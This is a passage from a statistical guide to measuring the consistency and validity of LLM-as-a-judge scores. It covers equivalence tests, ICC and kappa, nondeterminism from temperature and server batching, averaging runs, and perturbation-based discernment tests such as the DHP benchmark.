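*Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (Bach, Babic and colleagues, 2024) makes this mistake with an LLM judge. It studies the help desk at DNV, a company that classifies and certifies ships, where an LLM drafts replies to ship managers' technical questions and experts can edit or ignore the drafts. To measure how closely the drafts resembled the replies that the experts eventually sent, the study used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o to compare the two texts in 2,306 cases. In each of three separate runs, the model rated similarity of language, similarity of interpretation and overall similarity from 1 to 7. Although the model is long out of date, the reasoning is still common.

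Bach and colleagues report that analyses of variance showed no significant differences between runs and that Kendall's W ranged from 0.94 to 0.95. They say these results, along with similar-looking score distributions, suggest that the judge "applied consistent evaluation criteria across all runs".

The analyses of variance do not support that conclusion, since a judge scoring at random would usually produce the same result. Because there were so many cases, they do support the narrower conclusion that the average score probably stayed about the same between runs. Suppose the scores in a run have a standard deviation of about 2 points, slightly more than the paper reports for its combined scores. Two runs' averages could then differ by at most about 0.14 points without the F test becoming significant, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference would end within a quarter of a point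 of zero. This holds whether or not the analysis treated the cases as blocks. The p-value alone is not enough to show that the average was stable, because a much larger shift could have given the same p-value with only 20 cases.

Kendall's W measures how similarly several raters rank the same items. For judge A, the six stories are ranked within each run, and each story's ranks are added up. T1 comes last in every run, so its sum is 3, the lowest possible. The other sums are 7.5, 8.5, 11.5, 15 and 17.5. W compares the spread of these sums with the spread that identical rankings would produce. It ranges from 0, when all the sums are equal, to 1, when the rankings are identical. With a correction for ties, judge A's W is 0.95, about the same as in the DNV study.

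The p-value reported with W is easy to misread because it tests for differences between texts, not between runs. The documentation for *KendallW*, a function in the R package DescTools, calls the test "completely equivalent" to Friedman's, but it swaps the rows and columns of the Friedman test for a run effect. That test ranks the three runs within each story, whereas the test of W ranks the stories within each run. The DNV figures for overall similarity show the difference. The test statistic is 6,588, which is 3 × 2,305 × W, and it has 2,305 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of cases. A test comparing three runs would have two degrees of freedom.

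With a tiny p-value here, we reject the hypothesis that the runs' rankings are unrelated. Legendre's *Species Associations* describes the overall test as a test of independence. Rejecting independence is a very weak claim about a judge, because almost any judge that reads the texts will rank them somewhat similarly twice. Three unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.33 on average, not 0. With 2,306 cases, any W above about 0.35 is significant at the 0.05 level, and a W of 0.35 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.02 between pairs of runs.

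The size of W is much more informative than its p-value. Values of 0.94 to 0.95 correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.91 to 0.93, so the three runs put the cases in nearly the same order. This is limited evidence of consistency, though, because W depends only on ranks and would be unchanged if one run had scored every case exactly a point higher. W is also higher when the cases are easy to tell apart. The overall similarity scores clustered at 1 to 2 and at 6, since some drafts were close to the final reply while others were generic requests for more information. Much of the agreement comes from ranking one kind above the other, which is easy.

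Researchers usually calculate W for several different raters, but in the DNV study all three "raters" were the same judge. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* treats its repeated LLM scores as outputs of one system, not as agreement among independent raters.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the shift is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the researcher can claim stability only by rejecting it. The test needs a margin because researchers cannot establish from data that a shift is exactly zero.

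The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. With a margin of half a point, the researcher tests one null hypothesis that the shift is +0.5 or more and another that it is −0.5 or less. If the researcher can reject both at the 0.05 level, they can claim equivalence within half a point. The researcher can also check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies between −0.5 and +0.5, which gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

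For judge A, run 2 averaged 0.17 points above run 1. The standard error of that difference is the square root of 2 × 0.389 / 6, or 0.36, where 0.389 is the residual mean square from the analysis of variance. With 10 degrees of freedom, the 90% interval extends 1.81 standard errors either side, from −0.49 to 0.82.

The lower end is just inside the margin, so the test rejects a downward shift of half a point (p = 0.047). The upper end is well outside it, so the test does not reject an upward shift of half a point (p = 0.19). The results therefore do not show that Judge A's two runs are equivalent, even though the F test gave a p-value of 0.87. They do not show that the runs differ either. Halsey treats results like this as inconclusive and says the researcher needs more data.

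With a large study, the two kinds of test can seem to conflict in the opposite way. If judge A had scored 2,000 stories with the same scatter, and run 2 had come out 0.05 points higher, the difference would be significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.01). But the 90% interval would run from 0.02 to 0.08, well within the margin of half a point. Both results would be correct, because the shift would be real but far too small to matter.

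Lakens gives a formula for the number of observations an equivalence test needs. For two runs over the same texts, it becomes:

```
texts = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × residual variance / margin²
      = 8.57 × 0.778 / 0.25
      ≈ 27
```

The 1.645 comes from the 0.05 level. The 1.282 comes from a power of 80%, because the 20% chance of failure splits equally between the two tests. With about 27 texts, there would be an 80% chance of showing equivalence within half a point for judge A if the true shift is zero. If the true shift were 0.2 points, which is also inside the margin, the chance would fall to about 54%, so planning for a small shift is wise.

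Judge A also has three runs, which make three pairs. To claim that no two runs differ by half a point, the researcher needs all three pairs to pass. This requires no Holm correction, because having to pass every test makes a false claim less likely, but it also reduces power. With 27 texts and no true shifts, all three pairs would pass about 61% of the time, and it would take about 35 texts to raise this to 80%.

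### Choosing the margin

Almost any study can show equivalence if the margin is wide enough, so the strength of an equivalence claim depends on the reason for its margin. Researchers have justified the margins in published studies in several ways.

One way to set the margin is to use a fraction of the standard deviation of the scores. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), which used a five-point rating scale to compare two systems for adjusting sound, mentions a common rule of half a standard deviation. That rule would have given a margin of 0.44 points, but the study used a stricter 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference between the systems ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the result passed narrowly.

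The half-standard-deviation rule would change the verdict for judge A. The 18 scores have a standard deviation of 1.71, which gives a margin of 0.86. The interval from −0.49 to 0.82 fits within that margin, as do the intervals for the other two pairs of runs, so all three runs would count as equivalent. However, adding a few terrible stories to the sample would increase the standard deviation and widen the margin without making the judge any steadier. Lakens recommends setting the margin in raw points where this is a problem, which it usually is for a judge with a fixed scale.

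Another way is to compare the shift with human disagreement. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations, partly because this was smaller than the typical disagreement between annotators. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tested whether an LLM could replace one of several human annotators, and set its margin at a fraction of the natural variability among the humans. A margin based on human disagreement makes sense for replacing a person, but it is too lenient for comparing two runs of one judge, because people may disagree for good reasons, whereas the texts and instructions are the same in both runs.

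Medicine has a more direct standard, the smallest difference that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain rated on a 100 mm line, where patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same at a difference of 9 mm. For an LLM judge, we could show readers pairs of stories and find the smallest score gap at which they reliably prefer the higher-scoring one. This takes some work, but it connects the margin to quality as readers perceive it.

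When scores are used to make a decision, the margin can be based on the size of shift that would change the outcome. Suppose a school passes every story that averages 6 or more. T3 averages 5.67 with judge A, so an upward shift of about a third of a point would pass it. A margin of half a point would therefore be too wide for these six stories, and a margin of 0.3 would require about 74 texts. In a larger set, some text will always be near the pass mark, so the school would have to decide how many changed results it can tolerate and base the margin on the shift that would cause that many.

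If none of these is available, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. For judge A's six stories, that is a little over one point, which is wider than the gap between T4 and T5. A margin set this way depends more on the study's resources than on how large a shift matters, but stating it at least makes the study's weakness obvious.

A researcher can also report the smallest margin that the data would support and let readers decide whether it is small enough. Zhang and Yang do this when they test whether giving two versions of a judge the same background facts brings their scores closer together. The facts changed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, and the equivalence test ruled out effects of 0.143 or more. For judge A's first two runs, the smallest supported margin is 0.82 points. Reporting this figure does not replace fixing a margin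 in advance, because a researcher who has seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it.

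## Measuring how much repeated scores scatter

Judge A's three runs had nearly the same average, but no story received the same score in all three. Someone who relies on a single text's score, such as a student whose story is near the pass mark, needs to know how much that score would change if the judge scored the text again.

### Where the scatter comes from

An LLM writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a number called a logit for every possible token and converts the logits into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the conversion for a judge that chooses among several verdicts:

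```
probability of verdict i = exp(a_i / T) / sum of exp(a_j / T) over all verdicts j
```

Here *a* is a verdict's logit and *T* is the temperature. Suppose a judge is choosing between a 7 and an 8, and the logit for 7 is higher by one. At a temperature of 1, it returns the 7 about 73% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at 3 it falls to 58%. A higher temperature makes the judge return other scores more often, but the most likely score stays the same. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the most likely token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

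Li and colleagues ran open-weight judges ten times on each item at six temperatures. In one test, Qwen3-Next-80B scored two competing answers separately, and the higher score decided the verdict. Consecutive runs gave the same verdict 95% of the time at a temperature of 0.01, 87% at 1 and 76% at 3. Its agreement with human verdicts fell only from 54% to 52% over the same range. When the prompt also asked for reasons, the judge was less consistent at every temperature, and consecutive runs agreed only 63% of the time at a temperature of 3.

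Greedy decoding would give identical replies if the logits were always identical, but the logits vary slightly on a shared server. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

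*LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making model output repeatable, explains how this affects ordinary requests. A provider's server processes each request in a batch with whatever other requests have arrived, so batch size varies. The programs on the graphics processor (GPU) split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the logits. This usually doesn't affect the reply, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can change the most likely token when the top two are nearly tied. The model then continues from a different text, so the rest of the reply can change too.

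The best-known account of this mechanism is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines. The post traces the variation to the changing load on the server, not to the GPU finishing its parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. It shows that a GPU gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. Thinking Machines also sent a model 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. With "batch-invariant" programs, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

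A model's output can also vary with the hardware it runs on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that accuracy and reply length varied. The problem is worst for models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows. A judge that writes a page of analysis before its score therefore has many more chances to diverge than one that returns a single digit.

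Silent model updates, which can cause run effects, also add to the scatter if they happen between runs. Cohere's developer documentation page *predictable outputs* describes a seed, a number that fixes the random draws so that the same request gives the same reply. It warns that "under-the-hood updates to the model may invalidate the seed".

Temperature zero therefore removes the random draws but leaves the other two causes. Anthropic's developer documentation states that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Temperature zero also hides how close each decision was, as in the earlier example of true-or-false questions.

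### The within-text standard deviation and the repeatability limit

The most direct measure of scatter is the standard deviation of one text's repeated scores. Judge A gave T1 scores of 3, 4 and 3, which average 3.33. The squared differences from that average add up to 0.67, and dividing by two (one fewer than the number of runs) gives a variance of 0.33. The other five stories have the same variance, since each received two equal scores and one that was a point away. The average variance is therefore 0.33, and its square root, 0.58, is the within-text standard deviation.

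The earlier analysis of variance gave a slightly larger variance, 0.389, because it excluded differences between the runs' averages. This estimate includes them because they also affect a single score from a single run. Including them lowers the estimate here because the run averages differed less than they usually would by chance alone.

The repeatability limit turns the standard deviation into a statement about two scores:

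```
repeatability limit = 1.96 × √2 × within-text standard deviation
                    = 2.77 × 0.58
                    ≈ 1.6
```

If judge A scores the same story twice, the two scores should differ by less than 1.6 points about 95% of the time. The calculation includes √2 because both scores scatter, and the 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which only roughly fits whole-number scores. A one-point change is therefore normal for this judge, but a two-point change is a reason to check whether the model or the prompt has changed.

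The limit also helps when comparing different stories. In run 2, judge A gave T4 a 7 and T5 an 8. Two scores for the same story could easily differ by that much, so this run alone is not good evidence that the judge generally rates T5 higher.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only six stories and three runs. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.41 to 0.95, so the limit could be from about 1.1 to 2.6 points.

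A single standard deviation can also mislead if some texts' scores scatter much more than others'. Suppose a judge gave each story in one half of the set the same score on every run, while repeated scores for each story in the other half had a variance of 0.67. The average variance would still be 0.33 and the limit 1.6 points, but the limit would be zero for the first half and about 2.3 points for the second. Researchers should therefore look at each text's standard deviation before averaging, although this takes more than three runs.

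### The intraclass correlation for repeated runs

The ICC compares this scatter with the differences between the texts.

The six stories' averages have a variance of 3.05. Some of this is scatter, because each average is based on only three scores. A third of the within-text variance, 0.11, should come from this source, which leaves 2.94 for real differences between the stories in judge A's scoring. So

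```
ICC for one run           = 2.94 / (2.94 + 0.33)     = 0.90
ICC for the mean of three = 2.94 / (2.94 + 0.33 / 3) = 0.96
```

The 95% interval for the single-run figure is wide, from 0.67 to 0.98. Both figures would be lower for a set of more similar stories.

These are absolute-agreement ICCs, which count a shift in all of a run's scores as error, whereas consistency ICCs ignore it. If judge A had scored every story one point higher in run 3, the absolute-agreement ICC for one run would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.80, while the consistency ICC would have stayed at 0.88. Absolute agreement is the better choice whenever a shift between runs would matter.

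A paper that reports an ICC should also state whether it is for one run or for the mean of several. The two can differ a lot for a noisy judge. An ICC of 0.50 for one run becomes 0.83 for the mean of five.

### Exact agreement and flip rates

Exact agreement is the share of pairs of runs that gave a text the same score. For each of judge A's stories, one of the three pairs of runs matches, so exact agreement is only 33%, even though the judge's ICC is 0.90. The measures differ because exact agreement treats a change from 7 to 8 the same as a change from 7 to 1.

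Some agreement happens by chance, especially when there are few possible scores. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible value of that difference. If we draw two scores at random from all 18 that judge A gave, they match about 17% of the time, so kappa is (0.33 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.19. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but can also give more weight to larger disagreements.

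The flip rate is the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict. It is useful when the judge gives a verdict, such as pass or fail, or chooses between two answers. With a pass mark of 6, judge A failed T2 in two runs and passed it in one, so T2 has a flip rate of one third. T3 passed twice and failed once, which gives the same rate. The verdicts on the other four stories never changed, so the average flip rate across all six is 11%.

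A flip rate of 20% understates how often two runs disagree. With two possible verdicts, the chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. Flip rates also tend to be lower when there are few runs. A judge that tossed a fair coin would have an average flip rate of 25% over three runs, 38% over ten and 44% over fifty, so rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

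*The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate, a measure of how often the verdict reversed, averaged 13.6% across the two judges. Their median rates were 4% and 6%, well below the average because a minority of unstable questions raised it.

At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Part of the fall may be due to using ten trials per question instead of 50. The paper attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, which may be right, but the experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and this could cause flips too. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% even with no randomness of its own, and one question did reach 50% at temperature zero. Keeping the order fixed within each set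 of repeats would allow a study to measure scatter alone.

The same models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60, almost the same as judge A's, but the ICCs for a single score were only 0.58 and 0.77. Both answers to each question were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so scores varied little between texts, which lowers the ICC.

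### High ICCs with low kappas

These measures diverged in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026). Four models scored 122 short summaries of patients' cases, written by medical students. The rubric had six criteria, four scored from 0 to 2 and two scored 0 or 1. Each model used four prompts, with or without worked examples and with or without an instruction to think step by step. Each of the resulting 16 judges completed five runs at temperature zero within an hour or two.

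All 16 ICCs were at least 0.88, which looks excellent, but Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. This is partly because the ICCs are for the average of five runs, whereas kappa compares single runs. The third column below gives approximate ICCs for one run, calculated from the published values.

| Judge | ICC, mean of five runs | ICC, one run | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, no examples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
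| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Large, with examples | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

The single-run ICCs are much closer to the kappas. The remaining gap exists partly because kappa gives no credit for near misses. A school that plans to score each summary once should look at the last two columns, because the first column describes a procedure that costs five times as much.

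In the study by Stadler and colleagues, the ICC and kappa compare a judge's runs only with one another, so neither can show whether its scores are systematically higher or lower than the experts'. If a judge scored every summary one point too high in all five runs, neither coefficient would fall. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a high ICC with a low kappa may point to a systematic bias, perhaps because a model's scale is anchored differently from the experts', but the coefficients don't support that inference. Stability was also a poor guide to accuracy in this study. Claude without examples was perfectly repeatable but matched the experts' scores 59% of the time, compared with 76% for the less stable Mistral Large.

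Adding examples raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.59 to 0.94, and so did adding only an instruction to think step by step. The second result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning makes judges less consistent, because the final prompts told every model to return scores without explanation, so the judges wrote no reasoning that could vary.

### Three runs on three benchmarks

Prompts made much less difference in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), which tested judges with random sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and each completed three runs on three benchmarks. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. In SummEval, it scores summaries from 1 to 5. In MT-Bench, it picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie.

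| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha, SummaC | Krippendorff's alpha, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of these values reaches 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. On SummaC, adding examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt barely changed any of the three alphas.

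The newer models did better, but Lee, Hong and Thorne (2025) found in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* that strong proprietary models were not necessarily consistent judges.

On SummEval, all three judges' fluency scores were much less repeatable than the better judges' coherence scores. Fluency may be harder to score, or the summaries may have differed little in fluency.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs in early tests and found no significant change in the judges' self-agreement. This is expected, because alpha measures how well individual runs agree. More runs make the estimate of alpha more precise, but they don't make the runs agree more closely.

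### Identical requests and unstable rankings

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to study whether a model could predict from a partly finished calculation whether its answer would be correct. Before starting, they set a minimum stability that the model had to show as a judge. The model failed to meet it twice, so they never ran the main study. They had logged 52,988 attempted requests by then, but the two results below rest on much smaller samples.

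In the first test, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct, at temperature zero. The researchers then had the judge score some of the problems again and compared its rankings of the four solutions. The median rank correlation across 31 sets of solutions was 0.400, well below the 0.90 they required. Yet the probabilities changed very little, by a median of 0.007.

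The rankings were unstable because the four solutions to each problem usually differed too little to rank reliably. For about 84% of the problems, they were either all correct or all wrong. The closest two in a set typically differed in probability by about 0.0000000003, so even a tiny change could reverse their order. The low correlation of 0.400 is mostly a result of the choice of solutions, and the scores would have been stable enough for almost any other purpose.

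In the second test, a judge ranked ten solutions at a time. The researchers sent 100 requests, then sent the same requests again at least 24 hours later. The two rankings were identical for 78 of the 100 requests, below the required 99%. The top choice stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by two neighbouring solutions swapping places.

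All three figures describe the same data. Requiring an identical ranking is very strict, since a single swap among ten solutions counts as a failure. If only the winner matters, 95% is the relevant figure. Zhu and Zhang had chosen the strict measure in advance, so they could not switch to one that gave a better result.

They first suspected that the service had changed overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. The median share of identical rankings was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so waiting a day made almost no difference. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. This comparison helps separate ordinary scatter from changes in the service, since a lasting change would lower agreement between days but not within them.

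Repeated rankings varied at all four providers tested, with median same-day agreement ranging from 74.0% for Mistral to 87.9% for DeepSeek. Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each reply, a code that identifies the version of the system that produced it. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, even when its rankings did. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in one day, but replies with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than replies with different ones.

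Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight judge on their own server with batch-invariant software. Agreement was 98.7% while the server was quiet but fell to 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. This drop supports the theory that server load causes scatter, though the evidence comes from one model on one setup. The software also did not fully solve the problem, despite the perfect result that Thinking Machines reported. Researchers who run their own judge should test it under the load they expect in use.

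### Averaging over runs

The obvious remedy for scatter is to score each text several times and average the results. If the scatter in each run is independent, the standard deviation of the average is the within-text standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, *k*. For judge A:

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Repeatability limit | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
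| 1 | 0.58 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Halving the scatter of an average score takes four times as many runs, so detecting small differences between texts takes many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini's average scores for the two answers to a question were typically 0.36 points apart. With a standard deviation of 0.60, each answer needs about 22 scores to bring the margin of error below that gap. For GPT-4o-mini, whose typical gap was 0.19, each answer needs about 77.

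Repeated verdicts can be combined by majority vote, much as repeated scores can be averaged. If a judge gives one of two verdicts 80% of the time, a vote over three runs returns that verdict 90% of the time, and a vote over 11 runs returns it 99% of the time. But if the judge is split 55 to 45, a vote over 11 runs returns the more common verdict only 63% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found the same pattern. On average, 11 trials were enough for a vote to match the 50-trial majority 95% of the time, but for the less stable half of the questions, even 50 were not enough. It makes sense to start with a few runs for every text and spend the rest of the budget on texts whose scores or verdicts vary.

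Voting can also improve accuracy. On SummaC, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared a single run, a vote over three runs and a run with sampling switched off. The figures are balanced accuracy against human labels, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally.

| Judge | Single run, average | Vote over three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
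| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that switching off sampling harms performance. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop compared with a single run with sampling is at most 0.7 points, no larger than the normal variation between runs. The gain from voting is more convincing, and it suggests that several runs with sampling are better than one run without it, if the budget allows.

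Averaging more judgments does not help to rank texts to which the judge gives the same score on average. Zhu and Zhang simulated their first test with up to 500 yes-or-no judgments for each measurement, which would have taken 748,000 requests, and none of the 500 simulated studies passed. In another simulation, of the ten-solution rankings, two averages of five rankings each matched exactly 98% of the time. But that simulation assumed a true order from which each run departed only by swapping neighbouring solutions, and if two solutions are really tied, there is no true order for the average to approach.

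The square-root rule also fails when runs share an error. Ten runs within an hour probably use the same version of the service, so any shift caused by that version remains in the average. Errors that belong to the judge itself remain however far apart the runs are. Suppose judge A consistently scores T3 one point too high because T3 is long. The typical error in its score is then

```
typical error = √(repeated error² + within-text variance / k)
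```

This comes to 1.15 points for one run, 1.05 for the average of three and 1.02 for the average of ten. Averaging more runs cannot bring it below one point.

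## Testing whether scores follow text quality

Repeatable scores are no evidence that a judge responds to quality. Judge A's existing scores can show whether it tells the six stories apart, but a researcher has to change the texts to find out whether it does so because of their quality.

### The text effect

The two-way analysis of variance that tested for a run effect also tests for a text effect. Judge A's averages for the six stories are 3.33, 5.33, 5.67, 6.67, 7.33 and 8.33. Their squared differences from the overall average of 6.11 add up to 15.26. Multiplying by three, the number of runs, and dividing by five degrees of freedom gives a text mean square of 9.16. Dividing this by the same residual mean square as before, 0.389, gives F = 23.5. With 5 and 10 degrees of freedom, the p-value is below 0.001.

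Judge A therefore does not give all six stories the same long-run average, but the F test does not identify which stories differ. Tukey's method compares every pair while keeping the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. For these scores, two averages must be at least 1.77 points apart to count as different. Eight of the 15 pairs meet that threshold, five of them because T1 scored so low. T2 and T3 are only 0.33 points apart, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from −0.80 to 1.47, so either story could have the higher long-run average.

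The F test also doesn't show why the scores differ. They could depend on length, or on setting if the higher-scoring stories were set on ships. Judge B's F ratio is even larger, at 28.4, so both judges respond reliably to some features of the stories. But they disagree about T3, so those features are evidently not quite the same for each judge.

A judge's scores may follow length instead of quality. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On public sets of paired answers, these predictors picked the preferred answer 55 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the sets, RewardBench, had a control meant to stop longer answers from winning, but it overcorrected, and the shorter answer was the right choice in 59.7% of pairs. A judge could therefore agree with labels like these fairly often without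 assessing quality.

### Planting a difference

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a difference in quality. They damage a text in a known way, have the judge score the original and damaged versions in separate requests, and test the change in score. Topic and author are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the change.

Suppose we shuffle the paragraphs of the six stories and judge A scores each shuffled version three times.

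| Text | Original average | Shuffled average | Drop | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 3.33 | 3.67 | −0.33 | 1 |
| T2 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 1.00 | 3 |
| T3 | 5.67 | 5.00 | 0.67 | 2 |
| T4 | 6.67 | 4.67 | 2.00 | 5 |
| T5 | 7.33 | 5.67 | 1.67 | 4 |
| T6 | 8.33 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 6 |

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of those that went against the expected direction. Only T1's score rose, and that change has rank 1, so the sum is 1. If shuffling made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go up or down, which gives 64 equally likely patterns. Only two of them have a sum of 1 or less, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. We used a one-sided test because we fixed the expected direction before scoring anything.

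The test needs more than four stories. With four, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, so the result cannot be significant however badly the texts are damaged. More runs on the same stories would not help, because the story is the unit of analysis.

The size of the drop is more informative than the p-value. Here it averages 1.28 points, with a 95% interval (from a paired *t*-test) of 0.16 to 2.39. The changes for T1 and T3 are within the repeatability limit for an average of three runs, so we can't tell whether the shuffling affected judge A's scores for those two stories.

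Tests that use planted differences must also check that the edits made the text worse. Shuffling a story that is already told out of order might do it little harm, and a judge that kept its score would be right. In the study of scientific claims by Chen and colleagues, three people therefore compared each original with its edited version without knowing which was which. A majority confirmed the intended effect for 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim go beyond its evidence. For one kind of edit, which restated a single observation as a general fact, they confirmed only 26 of 45. Without this check, the judges would have lost marks for missing changes that people did not see either.

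Rewriting a text can also make unintended changes, such as to its length. One remedy is a sham edit, in which the same person or model rewrites the text without damaging it. Comparing the damaged version with the sham version removes any general effect of rewriting.

### From damaged texts to a discernment score

*DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) turned testing with planted differences into a standard procedure. DHP stands for "discernment of hierarchical perturbation". The perturbations are damage to the text, called hierarchical because they affect characters, words or whole sentences. The benchmark uses 100 texts from each of six datasets, covering summaries, story endings, answers to questions and translations.

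For news summaries, the character-level damage is random deletions or typos. The minor version changes 10 characters and the major version 50, in summaries that average 340 characters. At the word level, a language model replaces names and numbers with fictional ones or adds grammatical errors. At the sentence level, a script shuffles sentences, or a model inserts reworded copies of existing sentences. The judge scores the damaged text without seeing the original.

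The judge scores each summary separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each kind of damage, a one-sided Wilcoxon test on each criterion checks whether the originals scored higher than the damaged versions, which gives four p-values. The test uses only the change in each text's score, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can do equally well.

The next step combines the p-values. Ten experts chose which criterion each kind of damage should affect most, and their votes became weights. If four chose coherence, one chose consistency and five chose fluency, the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Then

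```
combined p        = 1 / (w_1/p_1 + w_2/p_2 + ...)
discernment score = log(combined p) / log(0.05)
```

A combined p-value of 0.05, the threshold for significance, gives a discernment score of 1, and a p-value of 0.0025 gives a score of 2. Wang and colleagues report both the average score over all kinds of damage and the lowest score, because a judge with a good average may still fail to detect one kind.

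The benchmark also has an unweighted version, but its printed formula omits the number of criteria. As a result, four nonsignificant p-values of 0.2 combine to exactly 0.05. The correct harmonic mean is 0.2, which gives a discernment score of 0.54.

The weights are meant to ensure that the judge lowers the right score, but they do this only partly, because a very small p-value can outweigh a small weight. Suppose a judge has p-values of 0.5 for coherence and fluency but 0.001 for consistency. With the weights above, the combined p-value is 0.0098 and the discernment score is 1.54, a clear pass, although nine of the ten experts expected the damage to affect something other than consistency.

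The discernment score also does not measure how much damage a judge detects. Suppose a judge lowers its score by one point for five of the 100 damaged summaries and leaves the other 95 unchanged. The usual Wilcoxon test discards the unchanged pairs, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.03, and the judge passes despite missing the damage in 95% of the summaries. A report should therefore include the average drop and the share of texts whose scores fell.

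That share needs a baseline too, because scores can fall by chance. When judge A scores the same story in two runs, the later score is lower a third of the time. If any drop in a single score counted as detection, judge A would wrongly detect damage in a third of undamaged stories.

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. The models tested included GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Vicuna 1.5. Most passed on average, but those with fewer than eight billion parameters often failed on the kind of damage they handled worst. Summaries of scientific articles were the hardest to judge, and only GPT-4 Turbo passed on every kind of damage to them.

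### Graded damage

One level of damage shows only whether a judge notices damage of that size. With graded damage, the researcher makes several versions of each text, each worse than the one before, and checks whether the scores fall steadily. Here are three patterns that the average score could follow:

| Pattern | No damage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Slope per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
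| Steady fall | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 | −0.84 |
| Late fall | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 3.2 | −0.88 |
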